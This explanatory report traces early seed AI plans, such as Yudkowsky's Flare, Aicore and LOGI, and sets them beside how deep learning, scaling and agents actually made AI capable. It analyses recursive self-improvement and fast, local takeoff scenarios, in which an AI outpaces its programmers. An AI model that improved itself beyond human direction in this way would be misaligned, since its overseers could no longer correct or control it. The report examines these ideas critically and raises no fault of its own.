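# Seed AI and deep learning: what was expected of self-rewriting AI and what happened

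## What is a seed AI, and what is a trained neural network?

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that understands its own design and can change it, so that each improvement makes it better at improving itself. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who around 2000 was a research fellow at a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky and the institute expected such a program to become superhumanly intelligent by rewriting its own source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read.

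The capable AI systems of 2026, by contrast, are neural networks, very large collections of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted until the network did well on examples. Nobody wrote those numbers, and for the most part nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. Companies nevertheless use these networks to help build the next ones, which has revived discussion of seed AI in a form its first proponents did not describe.

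### The intelligence explosion

The idea that a machine could design better machines is older than the term "seed AI". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it (quoted on the e-book site Bookmate).

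Good did not mention code in this argument. He thought that building an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, and much of his paper is a theory of how groups of neurons hold memory and meaning. His argument works only if each gain in ability is large enough to produce another. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers made this premise explicit, stating that more intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. Yampolskiy illustrates how the premise can fail with a program that makes other programs faster and is run on its own source code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain.

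In Yudkowsky's version of the intelligence explosion, an AI improves itself, whereas Good's machine designs another machine. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement rests on a distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Both involve an improver and a stock of material it works on, as evolution works on genes and human brains work on culture. In weak self-improvement, the stock can grow exponentially, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, but the improver stays roughly the same. In strong self-improvement, changes to the stock directly affect the improver's intelligence. Yudkowsky knew of no natural process that works this way.

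In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He thought people would first have to build a working general intelligence out of many specialised parts, and that human programmers would make nearly all of the early improvements.

### Rules and weights

A junk email filter can show how a trained network differs from an ordinary program. Suppose a programmer writes rules that move a message to the junk folder if it contains the word "prize" and the sender is not in the address book, or if more than half its letters are capitals. Anyone who knows the programming language can read this source code, find out why a message went to junk, and change the rule responsible.

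Now suppose the programmer writes no rules about junk. The new program gives every word in the dictionary a number, called its weight, which starts at zero. To classify a message, the program adds up the weights of its words and marks it as junk if the total is above zero. The programmer then supplies several thousand messages that people have already sorted. The program goes through them one by one and makes a small correction after each mistake. If it missed a junk message, it adds 0.1 to the weight of every word in that message. If it marked a legitimate message as junk, it subtracts 0.1 from each. After enough passes through the messages, "prize" may have a weight of 1.9 and "agenda" a weight of −1.2, though no person chose either number.

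This automatic adjustment is called training. The training program fits on a page, and anyone can read it. It produces a table of perhaps a hundred thousand numbers, and the table does the filtering. Harvard's Belfer Center draws the same contrast when it defines machine learning as models that learn patterns from data without anyone programming them with fixed rules.

A neural network stacks many such sums in layers. The totals from one layer pass through a simple operation, such as replacing negative totals with zero, and become the inputs of the next. During training, an algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. The blogger leerob, in *Understanding AI*, compares the weights to knobs and training to a loop that turns them a little on each of many rounds. Unlike the junk filter's weights, which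 each belong to a word, a weight in the middle of a deep network doesn't correspond to anything a person would have a name for, which is a large part of why weights are hard to interpret.

Language models such as those behind chatbots are networks of this kind, and they first learn to predict the next fragment of a text. Zhang and Li (2026) ran the experiment in *Recursive Self-Editing* on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with about 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 54 gigabytes, while the code for the arithmetic of such a network is only a few pages long. Each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per fragment of text, so reading one fragment takes around 54 billion operations. Researchers use the word "compute" for the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. Training takes far more compute than reading one fragment,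 because the model must go through an enormous amount of text and the procedure must also calculate all the corrections.

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky granted that neural networks are "generically intelligent", meaning that, given enough computing power, the same method can learn any problem in which small changes bring small improvements that the method can find. He denied that this made them generally intelligent, or a substitute for the many-part design he thought a mind required. Computing power turned out to matter more than the rest of the paper suggested.

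### Four things "improving itself" can mean

Self-improvement has a fairly plain meaning for a rule-based program, because the program and its source code are the same thing. A present-day system has more parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for the scaffold, which some engineers call a harness. The scaffold is the ordinary code and text around the model: its prompts (standing instructions), its memory, the tools it can call, and the control logic that determines what happens next. The model alone keeps nothing from one use to the next, so it needs the scaffold to carry on with a task.

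Suppose the owner of the learned junk filter wants it to catch more junk. The owner could raise the number for "prize" in the table by hand, or collect more sorted messages and run the training again. The owner could also leave the table alone and change the code around it, so that mail from known senders skips the filter. Or the owner could rewrite the training program, for instance to give weights to pairs of words, and train a new filter from scratch. A language-model agent can now do some version of each of these to itself or to its replacement, and people call all of these "self-improvement".

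Direct editing of the weights is the rarest method. In Zhang and Li's experiment, the model answered 500 mathematics problems and could compare its internal activity on those it got right and those it got wrong. It then wrote a short program that altered some of its own weights, with no training step. An automatic test on 500 hidden problems selected the best of eight such edits, and the edited model wrote the next batch of edits. Over five rounds, accuracy on a further 500 problems rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, which is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000, with four attempts per problem. No edit from the fifth round was worth keeping.

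In retraining, the usual training procedure, rather than the model, determines how each weight changes. The model supplies what goes into that procedure: practice problems, example answers, judgements of its own work, or the settings of the training run. SEAL, a 2025 system that Zhang and Li discuss, writes its own study material, and ordinary training then uses that material to change the weights.

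When an agent rewrites its scaffold, the weights stay frozen and the agent edits only readable text and code. Ren and colleagues describe such changes as typically faster than retraining and easier to undo. According to Turing Post, a publication about AI, most of today's "self-improving" agents do this and little else. How far it can take a system is uncertain. An analysis in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that a new scaffold can help the same weights find solutions they could not find before, but that any given weights have a best quality no scaffold can exceed. Under these assumptions, which are not measurements, a system may keep improving for quite a while, up to an unknown limit.

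The remaining possibility is for an AI to work on the code and methods that train its successor, a new model built partly or wholly by an earlier one. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that searches for better algorithms, including ones for training the models it runs on. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes the practice as spreading. Its *Technical primer*, from November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

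### Which of them is closest to a seed AI?

Scaffold rewriting looks the most like the 2002 picture, because a program reads its own source code, changes it, and runs the changed version. But most of what the system has learned is in the weights, which this does not change. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is mostly weak self-improvement, in which a nearly constant improver adds to a stock of tools and notes. Weight editing does change the improver, but so far the effects have been very small. A successor can be better than its predecessor at everything, including AI research. Building successors therefore comes closest to the original idea if what matters is whether the improver itself gets better, even though no program edits itself.

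Some people dispute that this deserves the name, partly because of the word "self". The old model helps to make a separate new model and then goes out of use. Yampolskiy noticed that a pure seed AI has the same problem, since hardly any of its original code would remain after enough rewrites. One solution he offered was to read the abbreviation RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement" and treat the system as trying to create a different system that serves the same goals better. The objection to successors is much weaker on that reading, and Good's argument does not require the improved machine to be the same one that designed it.

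It is harder to say how much of the work humans can do before a process no longer counts as self-improvement. Yampolskiy classed a loop that runs through human scientists as indirect, and doubted that it could properly be called self-improvement while the scientists themselves stayed the same. AISI notes that "recursive self-improvement" often means full automation, and by that standard nobody has it yet, though AI development is getting closer. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's statement that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. A broader definition counts any process in which an AI's gains make it better at producing further gains, in itself or in a successor. This definition treats human involvement as a matter of degree, so it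 is more useful for tracking a change that is partly complete.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that the loop would keep improving anything without people. The loop needs a way to tell better results from worse, which automatic tests can provide in coding, but much of research has no such test. Salvaggio also expects many copies of one model to converge on the same ideas. These doubts about whether successor-building can run unattended could be justified even if it is the closest thing to a seed AI that exists.

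### Takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond it. Forecasts of takeoff differ on speed and locality. A "hard" or "fast" takeoff lasts hours to months, while a "soft" or "slow" one lasts years or decades. In a local takeoff, a single project makes the passage alone and leaves everyone else behind. In a non-local one, many companies and countries advance more or less together, buying from and copying one another. A fast takeoff need not be local, since a dozen laboratories using the same published methods could all go through one in the same few months. A slow takeoff could also be local, with one well-protected project gradually pulling ahead over ten years.

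Seed AI makes it easy to imagine a takeoff that is both fast and local. If the program's intelligence is in its code, each round of improvement takes only as long as editing and testing that code, and everything it needs is already on the project's own machines. A system that has to train a successor must find the compute and wait for the training run to finish. Yudkowsky did not derive a timetable from the idea in his 2002 paper. He warned that the growth of human culture is a poor guide to the speed of self-improvement, because the minds producing it did not themselves improve, and that strong self-improvement might start slower than an exponential curve and later outpace it.

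The old picture combined several claims, some of which depend more than others on the kind of program involved. Good's argument requires only that a machine be able to design machines well, so it applies to a neural network as readily as to anything else. The image of an AI rewriting its mind line by line clearly does depend on the AI having source code to rewrite. It is less clear which of the other expectations depended on the AI being readable code: how fast the gains would compound, whether one project could keep them to itself, and whether the AI's goals would survive the changes.

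## How was an AI supposed to rewrite itself into superhuman intelligence?

The most detailed early answer is *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which sets out fourteen stages from the software of the time to a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than human. The first stage is a new programming language, and the last is an AI that has taken over its own improvement. Yudkowsky worked backwards from the seed AI. He had already posted a half-finished draft about its design, *Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), so he next asked what tools programmers would need to build one, and what they would need to build those tools.

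Tools mattered because he expected the job to take "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding and architectural design". He thought earlier researchers had gone wrong by hoping that a few simple principles, plus a lot of hardware or stored knowledge, would be enough. He also thought no single organisation could afford to write a whole mind, so he expected volunteers to write the core as open-source software and companies to write much of the rest for profit.

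Yudkowsky proposed funding seed AI by offering AI as a tool that helps programmers write and debug software. AI companies had often attracted investors by promising to replace human experts, a promise he called a minefield. By his figure, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a partial saving would be worth a lot. An AI that could repair other people's programs would also have learned part of what it needed to repair itself.

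### Flare: programs that other programs can edit

Yudkowsky named the new language Flare. In most languages a program is text, and another program can't safely change one rule in it without working out where the rule starts, what it does and what depends on it. Flare would instead store each program as a tree of labelled parts, in a data format called XML, and people or programs could attach notes to any part.

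In Flare, the junk mail filter's rule that looks for the word "prize" might carry a note on its purpose, a statement that it changes only the message's folder, and twenty test messages with the right answer for each. Flare finds parts by their labels, so adding a note doesn't affect the other parts. LISP, an older language popular in AI research, also lets programs edit programs, but it stores them as lists, where an item's meaning often depends on its position, so adding an item can change what the others mean.

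The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) describes how a weak early AI could use such notes. It would read the notes on a function, a named piece of a program, to learn what the function does, then change the function and run the new version. If the change broke one of the declared promises, the language would report an error. Otherwise, the AI could measure the new version against the attached tests. The AI would not need to decode machine instructions, which the institute thought would be beyond it at first. However, the institute did not think the language would solve much of the problem. It estimated that 90 percent of self-improving AI, or perhaps 97 percent, was a matter of cognitive science.

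### Aicore and the self-optimizing compiler

The AI would grow out of a framework called Aicore, which would supply general abilities such as planning, prediction and causal analysis. Programmers would add a module for each subject. A module for cash flow, for instance, would hold data structures for payments and balances, along with small routines to detect simple facts, such as that a payment is larger than usual. If Aicore had already learned to look for anomalies in another subject, it could, after a bit of experience, look for them in cash flow too.

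In the first version, nicknamed Chrystalyn, programmers would write these routines by hand, and the program could not alter its own architecture or learn a new subject on its own. It was meant to match Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko worked with rules of thumb and could modify them. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI, though his 2002 paper granted that its results were controversial and might have been mildly exaggerated.

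In the next few stages, programmers build some of Aicore's reasoning into the Flare language and rewrite Aicore in Flare, and copies of Aicore around the world start using a "Planetary AI Pool" to share the rules they have discovered. Yudkowsky worried that the pool might yield all its interesting results in the first two days.

He regarded the ninth stage, the self-optimizing compiler, as the first exciting one. A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a processor runs. This normally goes one way and loses information, such as comments and variable names. By this stage Aicore would have modules that understood Flare, other languages and machine instructions, and it could translate between them in any direction. It could then read every part of its own program, if necessary by translating the instructions in memory back into commented source code. Programmers could also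 write the whole AI in richly annotated Flare, which would otherwise run very slowly, and let the AI turn it into fast machine code.

This would still not be a seed AI. Yudkowsky expected a highly optimised version of the same design, perhaps with a few new tricks. Yampolskiy's program that speeds up its own code stops improving at roughly the same point. In the eleventh stage, Aicore Three, programmers would document some or all of Aicore's code in a form the AI could understand, and the AI would replace as much of it as possible with its own versions. Modules would also learn to work together without a person connecting them. Yudkowsky took the chance of a runaway at this point seriously enough to want the AI's goals to include nearly all the safety precautions of a full AI, but he doubted that the program would have the "fundamental spark of creativity" it needed.

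In the twelfth stage, which was optional, people would do most ordinary programming by telling an AI in plain language what the program should do. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would happen and thought it could be nearly as dangerous as nanotechnology. He said he mentioned it mostly in case someone wanted to talk to *Wired* about it.

### Elisson

Elisson was the full seed AI. Its programmers would explain its code, its architecture, and the reasoning behind that architecture in terms it could use. They would also give it the goal of thinking better, which meant representing, predicting and manipulating reality better. Elisson could then judge designs for a mind, including its own, by how well they served that goal.

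Yudkowsky thought an AI that understood itself would be "only a short step" from inventing something better. He argued that a search through all possible designs would in theory find any innovation, so a self-modifying mind that understands searching should be able to innovate in practice. This is probably the weakest step in the Plan. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, and nearly all of them do nothing useful. The hard part is knowing where to look, and the Plan has little on how Elisson would know this, beyond its programmers' intention to make it creative.

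At some point, a version of Elisson would show flashes of real intelligence and run up against the limits of its machine. What happened next would depend on how much computing power it needed:

- If the computers in the institute's basement were enough, hardware was not a problem.
- If a supercomputer was enough, the institute would quietly rent one for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars.
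- If the best available machine was too small, the researchers would keep working and try again when a significantly better one appeared.

In each case the large computer runs a design that people and earlier versions of the AI have already produced. Yudkowsky gave hardware a bigger role only in a fallback plan, in case nanotechnology arrived before AI. A "brute force" seed AI would then run on the extremely fast computers made possible by nanotechnology, and make up for its lack of intelligence by searching more widely.

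Once Elisson had enough hardware, Yudkowsky expected it to pass quickly through the human range. An AI near human level could redesign itself to be more efficient, which would make it more intelligent and allow another redesign. He added that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals, so programming ability should rise sharply around human level. He thought an AI was very unlikely to stay at human level. Once past it, he thought, the AI would need about two days to develop advanced nanotechnology, or a couple of weeks at most.

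There is very little evidence that programming skill rises sharply with intelligence. The comparison with Neanderthals can't show how steep the rise is, because they died out tens of thousands of years before computers existed. Yudkowsky based the shape of the curve on his earlier essay *Singularity Analysis*, which he had introduced as "a series of educated guesses".

### Why 2010, and preferably 2005?

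The target date for all this was 2010, and Yudkowsky preferred 2005. He presented neither date as a forecast. He feared that weapons based on nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule, would destroy humanity, and he thought there was about an even chance that the technology would exist by 2010. He expected AI around 2020 if research continued at its current rate, and the Plan was meant to bring that date forward by a decade or more.

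Yudkowsky hoped to have a version of Flare stable enough for AI work within one or two years, and a version of Chrystalyn that did something impressive in two or three. He did not expect many users before the fourth year, which left six years for everything from the compiler to Elisson. He called these times "wild guesses". He budgeted about $100,000 to get started, with $300,000 available so the project could survive at least three years. That would pay for one developer to work on Flare and for Yudkowsky himself to work on Aicore.

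### The ladder question

In July 2000 Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute, and in September, when the Plan was eight months old, he marked large parts of it obsolete, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He had written a second version of his design for a seed AI, which he announced in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The new design convinced him that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had thought, and that a private team could perhaps build one in three stages without an industry to support it. He kept the original strategy as a fallback.

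The 2002 paper, known as LOGI from the initials of its title, is more careful. It gives no schedule, and Yudkowsky spends most of it on the general intelligence that a seed AI would need before it could improve itself. He then discusses what would keep the improvement going.

He had distinguished weak from strong self-improvement a few weeks before the paper, in a mailing-list message, *Seed AI milestones* (2002). He equated weak self-improvement with learning. A student who learns calculus can use it to learn physics, but their brain still learns the same way. Strong self-improvement, in its most thorough form, changes the source code. By this definition, training a neural network is weak self-improvement, because the training procedure stays the same however much the weights change.

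Strong self-improvement can still run out. Yudkowsky compared it to climbing a ladder. From each rung the AI can see a certain number of possible improvements, and it keeps climbing only if making them gets it to the next rung, where it can see new ones. He also compared it to dominoes, where the important thing is how many more fall after the first, which depends on how they are arranged.

LOGI has no formula for this, but simple arithmetic illustrates it. If each improvement makes half of another one possible, on average, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to two, and the process dies out. If each makes nine-tenths of another possible, the total is ten. If each makes one or more possible, the total has no limit. A modest change in how many others each improvement makes possible can therefore decide whether the AI stalls or keeps improving.

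Yudkowsky described several ways self-improvement could stall. An optimizing compiler has a fixed set of routines and can do nothing more once it has applied them all. A program that searches for improvements, as a chess program searches for moves, can find more if it gets more computing power, but each further step takes several times as much as the last. A more capable AI might never run out of small improvements but still depend on its programmers for the large ones that reveal new kinds of improvement. An AI could keep improving without help only if its own changes made it smarter or more creative often enough.

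He wrote that nobody had any idea how much intelligence open-ended self-improvement would require, or how fast progress would be once it began. He had been much more confident in the Plan, where he expected the curve to rise sharply near human level.

He still thought an AI was unlikely to stay at human level for long. Humans are only the first species intelligent enough to ask the question, and he saw no reason why a limit on all possible minds should lie exactly at our level. Better hardware would also carry an AI past us. He estimated that the part of the brain behind the forehead had grown sixfold, relative to other primates, in five million years. Computing power per dollar, doubling every eighteen months, would grow sixfold in 3.9 years.

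The argument from coincidence is good evidence that AI would not stop permanently at human level. It is much weaker evidence that AI would pass through the human range quickly, because an AI could improve slowly the whole way and take many years to cross that range even with no special barrier there.

### A sense for code

Yudkowsky thought an AI might overtake people at programming before it matched them at anything else. Programming is hard for humans because we didn't evolve a sense for it. Our visual cortex picks out edges, shading and motion before we start thinking, but we have to reason through a program line by line. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who places one pixel at a time.

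An AI could have a sense for code, which humans lack. LOGI calls it a "codic modality", by analogy with the visual modality, the paper's term for the whole apparatus of sight. It would take in the programming language in which the AI was written, the machine instructions underneath, and a simplified language for teaching the AI the basics. With such a sense, an AI might notice that a loop repeats unnecessary work as directly as a person notices that a picture hangs crooked. Yudkowsky thought such an AI might not need human-level general intelligence to program better than a human.

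The idea required programmers to first understand the senses well enough to design a new one. LOGI describes what the codic modality would perceive but contains no design for it. Yudkowsky did not expect the modality to be available in the early stages.

### Who makes the improvements?

According to the LessWrong wiki's *Seed AI*, a seed AI probably starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code, without human intervention, until it reaches human level or beyond. But in LOGI, Yudkowsky wrote, "We cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core." He expected the first working seed AI to be far less intelligent than a person, but to already have all the main parts of a mind in crude form, built by its programmers.

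He did allow one exception, that a mindless process could in principle produce general intelligence, as evolution did. He found this disturbing because he could see no way to give such a process anything like human morals.

For a seed AI built by people, LOGI divides the work between humans and machine into four "epochs". The paper describes them in general terms, so this report uses the example of improving the part of the AI that searches its memory for anything relevant to its current situation.

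1. The AI can do no more than an optimizing compiler. It makes the memory search run faster without changing the method, and its programmers get no more from it than from an ordinary compiler.
2. The AI understands a handful of its components and can improve them. It might store the memories in a better data structure. The programmers learn from this how far the project has come, but it does not noticeably speed up their work.
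3. The AI does a significant share of the work, and may not be able to function without its own contributions. It constantly tunes the memory search, for example. Progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers, who might invent a way to store similar memories in the same place so that the AI no longer has to check them all.
4. The AI makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, including new search methods. The programmers remain ahead because they are better at it, or because there are more of them or the AI is slow.

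The list ends with humans still ahead of the AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that it left out the obvious next epochs, in which the AI equals and then overtakes its programmers, and explained that AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo. He gave no dates for the four epochs he listed and did not expect them to keep pace with overall intelligence. He thought an AI could start improving on its programmers' work well before it was their equal, just as compilers had already taken over most of the fine-tuning that people once did by hand.

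### Why not a neural network?

Neural networks were well known in 2002, but Yudkowsky did not expect one to become a general intelligence. He thought AI researchers suffered from "physics envy". Physicists win Nobel Prizes by finding one simple law beneath many phenomena, and AI researchers had spent fifty years looking for a similar law of intelligence. He expected a mind to be more like a body, with many organs that depend on one another. Evolution builds things that way, and anatomists divide each half of the human cerebral cortex into 52 areas.

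He also thought neural networks were popular because, like search trees and evolutionary algorithms, they were tools a programmer could set up without first building anything else. Eurisko was too complicated for anyone to reproduce in an afternoon, so hardly anyone reused its ideas. In his view, methods spread because they were convenient, so their popularity was little evidence of whether they could produce a mind. He also rejected the claim that neural networks had the same parallel architecture as the human brain, and thought even a comparison with an earthworm's brain would have been too generous.

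Yudkowsky argued in LOGI that an AI should learn most of what it knows from experience, and that the most important skill for its developers was "knowing what not to program". He called semantic networks, diagrams that link words such as "hamburger" and "food", poisonous to AI research. As an analogy, he imagined engineers who did not know how a calculator adds and tried to store the answer to every possible sum. They would need eighteen billion billion entries for numbers of the size that computers then commonly used. Some futurists would then blame their failure on a lack of computing power.

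Yudkowsky acknowledged that neural networks have one large advantage. A small random change to a network usually makes it slightly worse or slightly better, so a training procedure can improve it in many small steps. A small random change to an ordinary program usually makes it crash. This was a problem for seed AI, which was supposed to improve itself by rewriting its own code. He hoped that the sense for code might solve the problem in the long run. Until then, programmers would have to design error tolerance into the higher levels of the mind, whereas a brain gets it from its neurons.

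### What became of the plans

The Singularity Institute launched the Flare project in July 2001, led by the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. Yudkowsky told KurzweilAI, in *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), that the language would let an AI "introspect and tinker with its own source code". The institute hoped to have the first line of code in late August, according to the project's home page (Singularity Institute, 2001). It also warned there that Flare would probably not be ready when work on the AI began, in which case it would have to imitate Flare in Python, an existing language. The project officially ended in 2003, according to Timelines.

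Yudkowsky later disowned the designs as well. On his website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". He says he no longer considers LOGI's theory useful for building an AI from scratch, though he still thinks it is a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. But he describes his longer-term research, on the same page, as an attempt to work out formally how a mind could modify itself precisely, including the part that does the modifying.

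## How did AI actually become capable?

In 2003, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, "didn't work, and nothing else worked all that well either", Soares and Bensinger wrote in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a 2022 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). They defended seed AI as a reasonable guess for its time. At the time, nobody seemed likely to get much further without understanding intelligence, and someone who did understand it could build a small, clean program and leave it to improve itself. Instead, researchers produced a lot of intelligence by something closer to brute force, and they still understand rather little about how the resulting systems work.

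### Graphics chips

The turning point came in 2012 with AlexNet, a network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled. In that year's ImageNet contest, its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test pictures. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed visual features, missed 26.2%.

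Most of the techniques in AlexNet were old. The essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that writing the code for graphics chips mattered most, because it let AlexNet's creators train a far bigger network in about a week. Manufacturers had developed these chips for video games, which need the same simple calculation for millions of pixels at once. A layer of a neural network also needs a huge batch of small calculations, most of which don't depend on one another.

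In LOGI, Yudkowsky wrote that the senses were the one area where specialised AI was making real progress, because they depend least on the rest of a mind. He expected programmers to write the code for a sense directly, but AlexNet's first layer learned to respond to edges and patches of colour from the labelled photographs alone.

gwern's *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* describes a trap that kept most people from seeing this coming. While computers are weak and data is scarce, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge of a problem into the program. A general method that has to learn everything looks worst then, so it attracts little money, and nobody runs the many failed experiments needed to make it work. Supercomputers could probably have run an impressive network years earlier, but nobody knew which network to run. Researchers escaped the trap when a single gaming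 card became powerful enough that they could afford many failed experiments.

This is nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's 2002 explanation that neural networks got too much attention because they were easy to set up. They were easy to set up at small sizes, where they weren't very good. Soares and Bensinger accept that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go. In January 2015, Soares put the chance that it would go all the way to general AI at 10 to 40%.

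### Predicting the next word

In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Nearly all of today's language models use some version of it. Earlier networks for text processed one word at a time, which left much of a graphics chip idle. During training, a transformer can process every word of a passage at once.

The network relates words through an operation called attention. Take the sentence "The message contained the word 'prize', so the filter moved it to the junk folder." When the network processes "it", it calculates a score for each earlier word, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from each word according to its share. "Message" might get a share of 0.7 and "filter" 0.2. Training sets the weights that produce these scores, so nobody has to write a rule about pronouns.

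Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer for translation. In 2018, OpenAI began training transformers on a simpler task, predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. This first and longest stage of training is called pretraining. It needs no labels because the text itself contains the answers, so almost anything people have written can serve as training material. To predict well, a network has to learn facts to continue phrases like "the capital of Peru is" and some arithmetic to continue a worked sum. By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, could translate or answer questions after a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it specifically for either task.

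### The scaling law

Prediction error falls so regularly as models grow that researchers can fit a formula to it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better.
- N is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
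- A/N^a is the penalty for having too few weights. A sets its size, and a sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^b is the same kind of penalty for having too little data.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

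Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, and calculating the corrections takes about four more. DeepMind had two models that cost similar amounts by this rule, Gopher and the later, smaller Chinchilla:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
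| Penalty for size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla does better than Gopher with a quarter of the weights, because Gopher was trained on far too little text for its size. The typical probability given to the right token rises only from about 13.6% with Gopher to 14.4% with Chinchilla, but on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla about 67.5%. Researchers at Epoch AI later found problems with the fit and published different constants, under which Chinchilla still does better.

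The returns diminish steeply. With these constants, halving the penalty for data takes about twelve times as much text, and halving the penalty for size takes nearly eight times as many weights. Even so, the compute developers used for training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. How much of the progress came from compute rather than better algorithms is a separate argument.

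The formula does not depend on whether the system understands itself. A company could get a better model by buying more chips and collecting more text.

### Practice with an answer key

A pretrained model continues text plausibly, and plausible text includes wrong sums and broken programs. Companies first dealt with this by having people rate the model's answers and training it towards the ones the raters preferred, which is how OpenAI made ChatGPT in 2022. From 2024, companies put much more effort into reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

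Suppose a model attempts the same mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. Training adjusts the weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this kind of training had raised one model's accuracy on a difficult American school competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

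If all eight attempts fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. The method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and pretraining provides one. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had relied on a search through possible designs without explaining how the AI would choose where to search. Training on human text solves much of that problem for present models. A network trained on millions of working programs rarely produces a random string of symbols, so the search starts among programs that might do something useful.

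Agents came next. In an agent, a program called a scaffold runs a command the model has written, adds the output to the model's text, and prompts the model for the next command, perhaps hundreds of times. In 2023 Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench, a test of 2,294 real problems from open-source Python projects, and the best model they tried solved about 2%. By late 2025 the best agents solved more than 80% of a screened subset of 500 problems.

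### General ability came first

Until the mid-2020s, no leading model played a real part in its own design. The closest precedent was neural architecture search, in which one network proposes layouts for others. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le got good results from it in 2016, but proposing layouts didn't make the network a better researcher, and people came up with the transformer. GPT-3 could write an essay or a passable poem, but it had no way to inspect its own weights or run an experiment. The agents that AISI describes as now helping with AI research came after models had become quite generally capable.

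LOGI has the same order, but Yudkowsky expected general intelligence to come from a design in which people had worked out what each part was for. The first milestone in *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was for the parts to work in isolation. The second was for them all to work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, with every step arranged in advance. Language models never had a stage like this. For years the main sign of progress was a lower loss, and researchers often found out what a model could do only after training it.

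LOGI also calls any system that learns in a single domain, using a learning algorithm fixed in advance, "tool-level AI". Yudkowsky considered such AI highly overrated as a step towards anything better. A language model in pretraining fits the description fairly well, since its only domain is text and its algorithm doesn't change. But text is an unusual domain because people use it to describe all the others.

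He was right about the order but wrong about who would have to supply the complexity. A mind may well need many specialised parts, and a trained network may contain them, but if so, training produced them. That is closer to the exception he allowed in LOGI, in which a mindless process produces general intelligence, as evolution did. Training is much more efficient than evolution because it calculates a useful direction of change for every weight instead of waiting for a useful mutation to occur by chance.

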